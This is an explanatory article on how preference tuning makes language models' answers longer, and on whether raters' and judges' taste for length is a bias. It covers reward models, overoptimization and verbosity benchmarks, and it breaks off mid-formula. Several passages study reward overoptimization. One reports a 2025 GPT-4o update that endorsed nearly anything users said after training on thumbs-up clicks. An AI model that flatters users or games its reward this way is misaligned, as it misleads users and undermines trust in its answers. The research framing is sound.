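# Verbosity and Concision as Side Effects of Preference Tuning in Language Models

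## How preference tuning works and how its results are scored

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. By then the model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing and has had some practice at answering questions. Preference tuning moves it toward the answers that people like. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the technique famous, and it remains a standard stage in building assistants, alongside newer training on tasks where a program can check the result. Models usually write longer answers after preference tuning, though length is seldom among the developers' goals.

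Researchers usually measure the length of an answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The answer ends when the model chooses a special end token or reaches a limit that the operator has set. Any training that changes token probabilities can therefore change the length of answers, even if it doesn't seem related to length.

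*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two example answers to a user who asks how to sleep better. The short one, in the style of an early language model, uses 24 words to recommend a regular bedtime, less caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom. The long one has more than a hundred words under headings, with steps for tonight, daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. These two answers can illustrate what each stage of training does.

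### From predicting text to answering

A model that has only been pretrained may produce neither of them. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may add "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the pattern instead of answering the question. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, using the same loss as in pretraining.

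Later assistants built on the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs, and used some 13,000 prompts for the fine-tuning step. In this step, the model learns to imitate the demonstrations, including their length, but gets no information about which of two acceptable answers is better.

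### From a comparison to a reward

That information comes from a labeller who sees both sleep answers and picks one. If the labeller picks the long one, the data include the choice but not the reason for it. The labeller may have valued the advice about the clinician, or may have just thought the headings looked diligent. To collect more comparisons at a time, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

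A reward model turns such choices into a score. It is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that returns a single number for a prompt and a complete answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, R is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If the long sleep answer scores 1.5 and the short one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks the long one. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, adding ten to every reward doesn't change it, and a reward of 4.2 is meaningless without another to compare it with.

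Training adjusts R to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. For example, the penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%.

A probabilistic formula suits the data because people disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of some of the labellers. These models predicted 72% of those labellers' choices and 70% of the choices of labellers left out of training. Many comparisons are evidently close enough for a superficial feature to decide which response is preferred.

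### Raising the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, generates answers to a fresh set of prompts; the reward model scores them; an algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting point, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The quantity to maximize is

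E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give.

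This problem has an exact solution. Lambert derives it by putting both terms under one average and dividing by β. What remains is, apart from a constant, the divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, and a divergence is smallest when the two things match. The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With a large β, the policy stays close to the reference model, while with a small β, even a slight advantage in reward outweighs the reference model's probabilities.

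The effect is stronger than it may sound. Suppose the two sleep answers are the only ones possible, the reference model gives them equal probability, and their reward difference is still 1.

| β | Factor by which the odds of the long answer rise | Share of long answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 98% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the policy gives the long answer exactly as often as labellers choose it. At lower values, it exaggerates their preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in RLHF, set β to 0.04. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, and a model has many more than two answers to choose from, but the policy still exaggerates labellers' preferences, so a three-to-one majority among them can become a near-universal habit in the policy.

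Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each answer's score with a forecast from another learned model. It raises the reward by making the tokens of answers that score above the forecast more probable, and it limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no forecasting model and instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers sampled for the same prompt.

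The formula that gives the best policy for a reward can also be solved for the reward. The result is β times the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) uses this to train the policy directly on the labelled pairs with a simple classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs less compute than PPO and is easier to run, and developers of open models adopted it widely from late 2023.

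### Judges, win rates and best-of-n

Developers mostly test whether a tuned model is better by again asking which of two answers is preferred. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers compared answers from the largest InstructGPT model with answers from GPT-3, the model it started from, and preferred InstructGPT's in 85% of comparisons. That figure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a baseline's.

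Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as a judge, with instructions to pick the better of two answers. Those instructions can conflict. A widely used judge prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to weigh but also includes an instruction not to let the length of the responses influence the verdict, even though more detail usually takes more words.

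When Singhal and colleagues compared a PPO-trained model with its fine-tuned starting point on 500 questions, simulated annotators preferred the PPO model 58% of the time. With a sample of that size, chance alone can move this win rate by about four points either way. Win rates also ignore how much better the preferred answer is, so a model that is slightly better on every prompt scores higher than one that is far better on half the prompts and slightly worse on the rest. They also depend on the judges' preferences. Singhal and colleagues warned that their simulated annotators might favour long answers. This concern later led evaluators to adopt length-controlled win rates, which estimate how a model would fare if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

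Rewards can also improve results without any training. In best-of-n selection, the model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. The answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is selected. The average reward is 0.51 across all twenty answers and 0.76 across the five selected ones.

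Selection can also use any other numerical measure, such as length. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight answers, regardless of reward, the average length on their question-answering task rose from 100 tokens to 141.

### When the score comes apart from quality

Preference tuning optimizes a reward that only approximates quality. Each reward can be treated as true quality plus an error. The errors roughly cancel across a random batch of answers, but not among the highest-scoring ones, because a favourable error is one way for an answer to score highly. Drawing more samples or training for longer increases the share of the reward gain that can come from error. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The problem is worst when the errors follow a pattern, because the model can then learn to produce more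 and more of a feature that is reliably over-rewarded.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others. They scored the results with both the proxy and gold models. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. With larger proxies, the gold score fell later and more gradually. Larger policies ended up with about the same gap between the two scores as smaller ones.

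Later work has kept and extended this account. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the gold reward as rising with the square root of the divergence before it declines, and notes that researchers have found the same inverted U in direct methods, which have no separate reward model. The original experiment used another learned model as its gold standard, so its curves are better evidence for the mechanism than for where the turning point lies for human readers.

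Over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy earns high rewards on new prompts too. The fault lies in what the reward measures, so ordinary checks can miss it. In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert describes how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because it endorsed nearly anything users told it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal outweighed the others in training. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though some expert testers had reported that it felt off.

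The divergence penalty limits this kind of damage but does not eliminate it. The penalty depends only on how far the tuned model moves from the reference model, so a small β allows equally large changes whether they improve the answers or only raise their scores.

Preference tuning can easily make a model's answers longer. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, PPO lengthened the average answer on the question-answering task from 100 tokens to 230. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answers in a well-known dialogue dataset were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones, yet a policy trained on those pairs with DPO wrote answers that were on average twice as long as those in the data. Both studies used small models that are now old, but the tendency has persisted. In the November 2026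 edition of the textbook, Lambert still treats longer answers as the normal result of RLHF and attributes this to average users, who often like longer and more complete answers.

Under that explanation, the long answer about sleep could have won the comparison for two different reasons. It contains information that the short one lacks, which a reader with chronic insomnia may be glad to have. It also has headings and restatements, which could have swayed the comparison without helping anyone. Why does the length of answers change when nobody asked for it, and is the change an improvement?

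## What length, verbosity and concision mean

Whether the longer sleep answer is an improvement depends on what its reader wanted, which a token count doesn't measure. Length is a count of tokens, words or characters. Verbosity is text that one could delete from an answer without making it less useful to the reader. Concision means giving the reader everything they need in little text. The 24-word sleep answer is concise for someone who wants a reminder of the basics, but short and not concise for someone who has slept badly for months, because it leaves out the advice to see a clinician.

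When two sentences state the same fact, the deletion test should count only one as surplus, because an editor can cut either one but not both. An answer with no deletable sentences can still waste words if every sentence could be half as long.

Repetition is usually verbose, but repeating a recipe's warning about a hot handle is useful at the step where the cook reaches for it. Bullet points and headings add few characters but take up a lot of screen space. They can make a long answer quicker to search and a short one tiresome. A hedge is verbose only when it carries no information. The single word "probably" indicates that a forecast could be wrong, whereas "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" could precede almost any advice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives that phrase as an example of excessive hedging.

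An answer cut off by a token limit is short by accident. In one example in the same document, a user wants changes throughout a file that is too long to fit in the 1,024-token limit. OpenAI wants the model to edit the first part of the file and offer to continue. It doesn't want a reply that breaks off mid-message or an abridged file with gaps for the user to fill, which would be short but not concise.

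Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer, often out of the user's sight. A one-word answer can follow thousands of reasoning tokens, which cost money and make the user wait but don't add to what the user has to read.

### A cyclist's question about rain

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, compares two models' answers to a San Francisco cyclist who asks whether they can ride from the Mission to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The table sorts the words of each answer by the information they give the cyclist.

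| Content | GPT-5.5 Instant (words) | GPT-5.6 Sol (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: the ride should be dry | 20 | 5 |
| Lead-in to a list | 5 | 0 |
| No rain in the forecast | 8 | 8 |
| Headwind | 31 | 21 |
| Drop in temperature | 29 | 0 |
| Mist and damp near the coast | 47 | 0 |
| What to wear | 9 | 16 |
| Surf and rip currents | 28 | 0 |
| Offer to watch the forecast | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 177 | 70 |

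GPT-5.5 Instant opens with "Probably yes" and then restates it in 18 words, adding only that the answer is based on the forecast. The lead-in to the list adds nothing. The line about rain supports the answer. Two sentences on wind give its strength and explain that it will slow the rider down rather than wet them. GPT-5.6 Sol conveys this by calling wind the bigger factor. The drop in temperature from the upper to the low 60s Fahrenheit matters mainly for clothing, which the later advice to bring a windbreaker covers.

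The three sentences on mist are harder to dismiss because they describe the one way this cyclist might still get damp, and they mention that a cotton shirt could feel clammy by the beach. Mist won't soak anyone, but a person who asks about getting wet may well want to know about it. The final sentence, on dangerous surf, has nothing to do with cycling.

GPT-5.6 Sol's answer has some surplus too. It says a rain shell is unnecessary, which the cyclist can work out from the statement that no rain is expected. The closing offer to send an alert if rain appears takes up 20 of the 70 words, and the cyclist didn't ask for it. The answer also includes a weather widget, whose contents a word count doesn't include.

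OpenAI prefers Sol's answer because it answers the real question first, identifies wind as the main issue and keeps only the details the rider needs. But both answers open with the verdict. The claim about details is true of the lead-in and the restated verdict but doubtful for the mist.

The cyclist then adds that they are leaving at around 5:30. GPT-5.5 Instant takes 166 words to cover rain, temperature, wind and fog again, summarize the ride in two legs and repeat its advice to bring a wind shell. GPT-5.6 Sol takes 50 words to confirm that no rain is due, recommend the windbreaker again and mention cooler air near the coast. Most of the longer reply would have been useful to someone asking for the first time, so whether a reply is verbose depends on what the reader already knows. The longer reply does include one new and useful detail missing from Sol's, that the ride home will feel much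 colder. OpenAI chose this conversation to present a product, so it shows the intended change but not how often users will see it.

### Readers with different needs

The sentence about rip currents is possibly vital to a cyclist who goes for a swim but useless to one who turns round at the beach. The model has no information about which of them is asking. A caveat is worth including if p × b is greater than c, where p is the share of readers who need it, b is its value to each of them, and c is the burden of reading it for each reader. At 240 words a minute, 28 words take seven seconds to read. If one cyclist in a hundred swims, the other ninety-nine together spend under twelve minutes reading the warning, which seems justified by the risk of drowning. The case for a caveat about a clammy shirt is weaker. Shortening the warning to "Rip currents today, so don't swim" reduces c, since six words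 take a second and a half to read.

A labeller who compares two replies to someone else's question has to guess p and b, because neither can be determined from the answer alone.

Concision has to be judged by the reader's purpose, not by the information in the text. A carpenter who needs the solution of 3x + 5 = 20 for a measurement wants "x = 5". A student who sends the same equation may need the subtraction and the division on separate lines, and perhaps a second example. An expert could compress those steps without losing any information, but the student could no longer follow them. Some redundancy is also reasonable, since neither the student nor the model can tell in advance which step will cause trouble.

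OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its examples. It wants a model asked for the capital of France to answer in one sentence naming Paris. But it counts "about 100" alone as a violation when the question is how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, because the reader cannot judge an estimate without knowing its assumptions.

### Measuring excess on simple questions

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring verbosity on questions where readers hardly differ about how long the answer should be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* with YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts released in January. Sixty of the prompts are empty of content or unclear, such as "42" or "it doesn't work", and need only a short request for clarification or an acknowledgement. Another 126 are factual questions with one short answer, and 118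 call for a single line of code.

For each prompt the team wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. They revised or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing about it. The score for a reply is

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

where L is the length of the reply and B that of the minimal answer, both in characters, because models divide text into tokens differently. If the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water is "0" and the reply is 147 characters long, the YapScore is 146. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores in the three categories, so lower is less verbose.

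The team tested 76 models and model variants without a system prompt, the text a company places before each conversation to steer its product. The scores therefore describe the models themselves, not the apps most people use.

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
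| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Models in the middle of the full ranking wrote about 274 surplus characters, or some 45 words, on questions that need a few words at most. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, came first. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly more verbose, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21). Small gaps in rank mean little. For example, the uncertainty ranges of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap.

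Models' verbosity varies more across categories than the totals suggest. GPT-5 was the tersest model on factual questions but added a median of 272.5 characters when the input was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash answered a prompt containing only "42" with an essay on molybdenum, rainbows, Jackie Robinson and Lewis Carroll. Borisov and colleagues attribute such replies to a trained habit of offering substance instead of asking what the user meant. That is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so the benchmark cannot show whether tuning caused the habit.

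Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on the score, which covers only the visible text. Claude Opus 4.5's score was almost unchanged at 99.2, DeepSeek V3.2's halved to 215, and Qwen-Plus's tripled from 267 to 800.

YapBench does not test correctness, on the grounds that nearly any assistant can answer its factual and coding prompts. But the extra text in an answer can still be wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then said Pluto was larger in diameter, although its own figures were 2,377 km for Pluto and 4,879 km for Mercury. Higher scores are worse, and the false sentence raises the score only by its length, as a true one would. An empty reply would get a perfect score of zero. The benchmark also does not yet include tasks that deserve a long answer, which the team plans to add as a control. Ranking first on YapBench is therefore evidence that a model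 is brief when it should be, but not that it can write a full explanation. Even for short-answer prompts, the benchmark relies on an assumption about what the typical user needs. A beginner who asks how to count the lines in a file may want to know what the "-l" in "wc -l file.txt" does.

### Writing more when uncertain

Uncertainty about the answer may cause some surplus text. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call it verbosity compensation when a model told to be concise writes a reply that could be compressed without losing information. They compare it to how people hesitate when unsure.

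One study tested 14 models on questions from five datasets. The material included research papers, whole books and film scripts, and exam questions with the answer options turned into hints. Every correct answer had at most three words. The prompt told the models to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if they could. The study counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. On average, Llama 3 70B gave verbose replies 13.6% of the time and Mistral 7B 74.2%. GPT-4's rate was 50.4%.

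Verbose replies were also worse. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply was 27.6 percentage points lower for verbose replies than for concise ones. That measure normally favours longer text, which has more chances to include the right words. Verbose replies also had higher uncertainty in all five datasets. For open models, the team estimated uncertainty using perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of its reply. For closed models, they measured how much several replies to the same question differed. In a further experiment, the team passed the question to a stronger model whenever a reply was verbose. This cut the share of verbose replies on Qasper from 63.8% to 16.2% for a system that began with Mistral.

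Uncertainty and verbosity are correlated, but hard questions could produce both. The three-token rule is also cruder than the definition behind it, because it counts some replies as verbose when their fault is something other than excess words. One model, asked for the size of a dataset, replied "It is very large" when the answer was 3029. Another, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes. The first reply is vague, and the second is a set of guesses.

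Uncertainty probably doesn't explain most of the verbosity in models newer than those from 2024. On YapBench, models from 2025 added dozens or hundreds of characters to their answers to questions about capitals and chemical symbols, where they had little to be uncertain about.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) lists reasons for both longer and shorter responses, without ranking them, under the heading "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". The reasons for longer responses are thorough and educational detail, a willingness to do laborious tasks, and the value of a finished piece of code or email over a fragment. The reasons for shorter ones are token limits and the waste of users' time and developers' money on uninformative or redundant text. OpenAI intended the document partly as guidance for the people who label data for RLHF, though it had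 not yet used it in that form. A labeller who consults it on the two sleep answers will find support for either.

OpenAI kept both lists in the October 2025 edition and added the warning against excessive hedging, disclaimers and apologies. Another passage recommends longer answers for complicated topics, step-by-step advice and sensitive matters, and shorter ones for chat, simple factual questions and trading ideas. In voice conversations, replies should be brief by default, but a brief reply violates the guidance if the user has asked for the causes of the First World War in detail.

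OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to the guidance on length in either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes depth and format as defaults that users and developers can override. It also describes the Model Spec as partly a target that current models do not fully meet. The record of updates supports this. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses, but in August it used GPT-5.5 Instant as the wordy model in the cyclist comparison.

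Anthropic's recent instructions more plainly favor brevity. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noted a new line in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, under which Claude "keeps responses focused, brief, and concise to avoid overwhelming the person." Anthropic also revised an existing rule against over-formatting. Breunig (2026), in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, sees the differences from the previous prompt as a sign that companies must keep adjusting their instructions as models' quirks change. The brevity line affects the product without retraining the model, so developers who use the model with their own prompts may see longer answers.

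Length can also affect safety. In its safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model's responses were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where extra detail can do harm.

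## Whether favouring longer answers is a bias

Researchers often treat a taste for long answers as a fault in whoever does the rating. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People and judges prefer longer answers.
2. The extra length adds no quality.
3. A preference for something that adds no quality is a bias.
4. Therefore the preference for longer answers is a bias.

The argument that favouring longer answers is a bias works only if the extra length in the preferred answers is worthless. Most evidence of the preference comes from ordinary answers, and a long ordinary answer often contains things that a short one lacks. Researchers have to pad answers on purpose to isolate the effect of length, and judges differ much more in how they treat padding than in how they treat long ordinary answers.

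A rater can take length into account without being biased, because length bias is an effect of length on the choice between answers of equal quality. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that evaluators should consider verbosity, unlike race or gender. A rater who marks down the cyclist's 177-word forecast for its sentence on rip currents may be doing the job properly.

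### What people choose

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model was often too verbose and attributed this to over-optimization and to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The word "look" suggests that OpenAI thought the trainers were mistaken, but it published no figures and no check of whether the longer answers were more comprehensive. Because training exaggerates labellers' preferences, ChatGPT's verbosity is poor evidence of how strongly its trainers preferred longer answers.

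Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives voting results from people who asked their own questions. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, built a leaderboard into a chat app. The app occasionally shows a user two answers, one from the model they have been using and one from a rival, without naming the models. The user picks one, or marks both as good or both as bad. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If an answer's side of the screen doesn't affect the vote, the remaining 13% or so were ties.

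These users knew what they wanted, which a labeller has to guess. But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, and two answers that differ by that much may be different kinds of document, such as a finished report and an outline.

Scale AI tried to isolate the effect of length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula. Leaving out two terms for position and for which model the user was already talking to, the chance of a win becomes

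P(m₁ preferred to m₂) = σ(s₁ − s₂ + γ · φ)

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two models, φ lists the differences between their answers in token count, Markdown formatting and loading time, and γ gives the weight of each difference. All three weights came out positive, so users tended to prefer longer, more heavily formatted and slower answers. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Scale AI concludes that a user bias towards longer responses had partly driven their original ranks.

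The result for loading time is a reason to doubt that conclusion, since users are unlikely to enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought, but it concedes that factors it didn't observe could explain all these correlations. Slower and longer answers may have been better. The strength terms account for a model's average quality but not for the difference between its good answers and its bad ones. If a model writes more when it has more useful content to give, the length coefficient includes the value of that content. The same problem affects the positive length coefficient on Chatbot Arena, an older leaderboard of this kind.

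Other data show the same tendency, but more weakly. In *Preference learning in shades of gray (2026)*, the responses that people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and length alone could not distinguish the two. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study that limited answers to 300 words, found that the preference for longer answers grew with the gap in length but weakened once the gap passed 100 words. It suggests that very long answers may have contained gibberish, since the models wrote poorly in some languages. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, human annotators favoured the longer answer when the gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

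People tend to choose longer answers, but only up to a point. It is unclear why the tendency persisted in Scale AI's app even when the answers differed by 2,000 tokens. Users there may have asked for long pieces of work, and they could skim, whereas annotators are supposed to read everything.

### What judges choose

In 2023, Saito and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers from a single small model, Vicuna-7B. They generated 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, including one for a travel blog about Hawaii. GPT-4 saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the team recorded a draw unless it picked the same answer both times. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always picked it. The team did not count this as proof of bias, because Vicuna's longer answers might have been better.

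They therefore compared GPT-4 with people, using a set of dialogues in which a person had already chosen the more helpful of two. Their measure of bias is

P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328, meaning that its rate of disagreement with the person was 33 percentage points higher when the person had preferred the shorter answer. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

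A judge that made no mistakes could score higher on this measure than one that copied every human mistake, which would score zero. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and that people pick the worse answer at random 20% of the time. A flawless judge would then disagree with 27% of the choices that favour the shorter answer but only 14% of those that favour the longer one, for a score of 0.13. GPT-4's score is well above that, so GPT-4 probably did favour length more than people did, though human error may account for part of its score. *PARIKSHA*, however, found that people leaned slightly more towards longer answers than the judges did.

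*AudioJudge* (2025) comes closer to holding quality fixed on ordinary answers. It examines pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, where one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every judge tested preferred the longer answer significantly more often. A tie is a coarse rating, however, so the longer answer may still have been slightly better. The preference made little difference to the ranking of models, because ties were only about 20% of the data and no particular model benefited.

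The largest recent study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to contradict all this. It tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, on pairs from MT-Bench, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for each judge. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, so length differences explained almost none of the variation in verdicts. The study concludes that verbosity bias is much smaller than the 2023 literature reported.

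But this correlation doesn't measure bias in the sense of favouring the longer of two equally good answers. It also depends on whether the longer answers in the set happened to be better or worse, so a biased judge could show no correlation and an unbiased judge a positive one. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions. Their result is good evidence that length doesn't dominate current judges' verdicts on this benchmark, but weaker evidence about how those judges would treat padded answers.

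### Padding answers and cutting them short

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether judges prefer longer answers that add no new facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following, then expanded each one with elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. If the added text is filler, an unbiased judge should call a tie. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, so +1 means it always picks the longer.

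Another 25 pairs each contain a full answer and the same answer cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The full answers average 485 words. In these pairs, the longer answer is more complete.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Padding score, combined prompt | Chose full answer over cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
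| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama picked the longer answer in 22 more pairs than it picked the shorter one, while Claude picked the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one. On this basis, Soumik classes Llama and the two Gemini models as favouring length regardless of content, and Claude and GPT-4o as more sensitive to quality.

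The data support the first half of that claim better than the second. With 50 pairs, chance can move a score by up to about 0.28 either way, so the scores of Claude and GPT-4o can't be distinguished from zero. Both scores turned positive when the prompt asked the judge to reason step by step, and rose further when the combined prompt also asked for separate marks on five criteria, including completeness. Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025. All five models also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues, where Llama's correlation between length and verdict was 0.0011. A judge can evidently have a clear preference for padding that does not show up in a raw correlation on ordinary answers.

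In most cases, asking for more careful judgement did not reduce the judges' preference for padding. The combined prompt, with each pair shown in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%, but both models' padding scores also rose. Human labellers may reward elaboration too, in which case a judge that predicts their labels better will also favour elaboration more. But the procedure also changed other things, including how often the judges declared ties.

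The cut answers are weaker evidence than the high percentages suggest, because a judge that only counted words would choose the full answer, just as a careful reader would. The test only rules out judges that can't tell a full answer from a cut one. The case for bias therefore rests on the padded pairs, which are imperfect evidence. In 16 of the 50, the answer meant to be longer was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored these pairs by actual length. Elaboration without new facts can also help a reader, as an extra worked step helps a student. Nobody asked people whether they found the padded answers equal to the short ones.

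Soumik did ask people about formatting, using another set of pairs in which one answer was in Markdown and the other had the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two annotators preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, because one annotator was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of pairs. The gap is still large enough to suggest a bias that the annotators didn't share. Longer answers often have more headings and bullet points, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting.

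Any test that relies on rewriting has a similar problem. A model told to lengthen an answer may also change its tone or fix its mistakes, and a rater may be reacting to those changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. For length, this means lengthening an answer, shortening the result, and comparing the two rewrites. Because both versions have been rewritten, the comparison cancels out much of the effect of rewriting itself. Without such a correction, the estimated effect of length can be badly off.

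Mathematics avoids these disputes because one can check which solution is right and vary its length without changing its correctness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on grade-school problems, using a prompt to make solutions two or three times longer while keeping their answers. An older model, DeBERTa, preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was verbose, but only 49.5% when it was concise. A newer model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, preferred the correct solution 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. Length causes errors in both models, but the newer one errs by penalizing longer solutions.

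### Information and its value to the reader

The claim that extra length adds no quality is plainly false of many ordinary answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges reward long answers mainly for the information in them. They split the quality that a rater sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

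Desirability is the probability that the rater will accept the answer, given things like correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. By definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it usually grows with length.

To measure information mass, they use a form of entropy that John von Neumann devised for quantum physics. Applied to text, it starts from the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a language model computes for the tokens of an answer. The formula is

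H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

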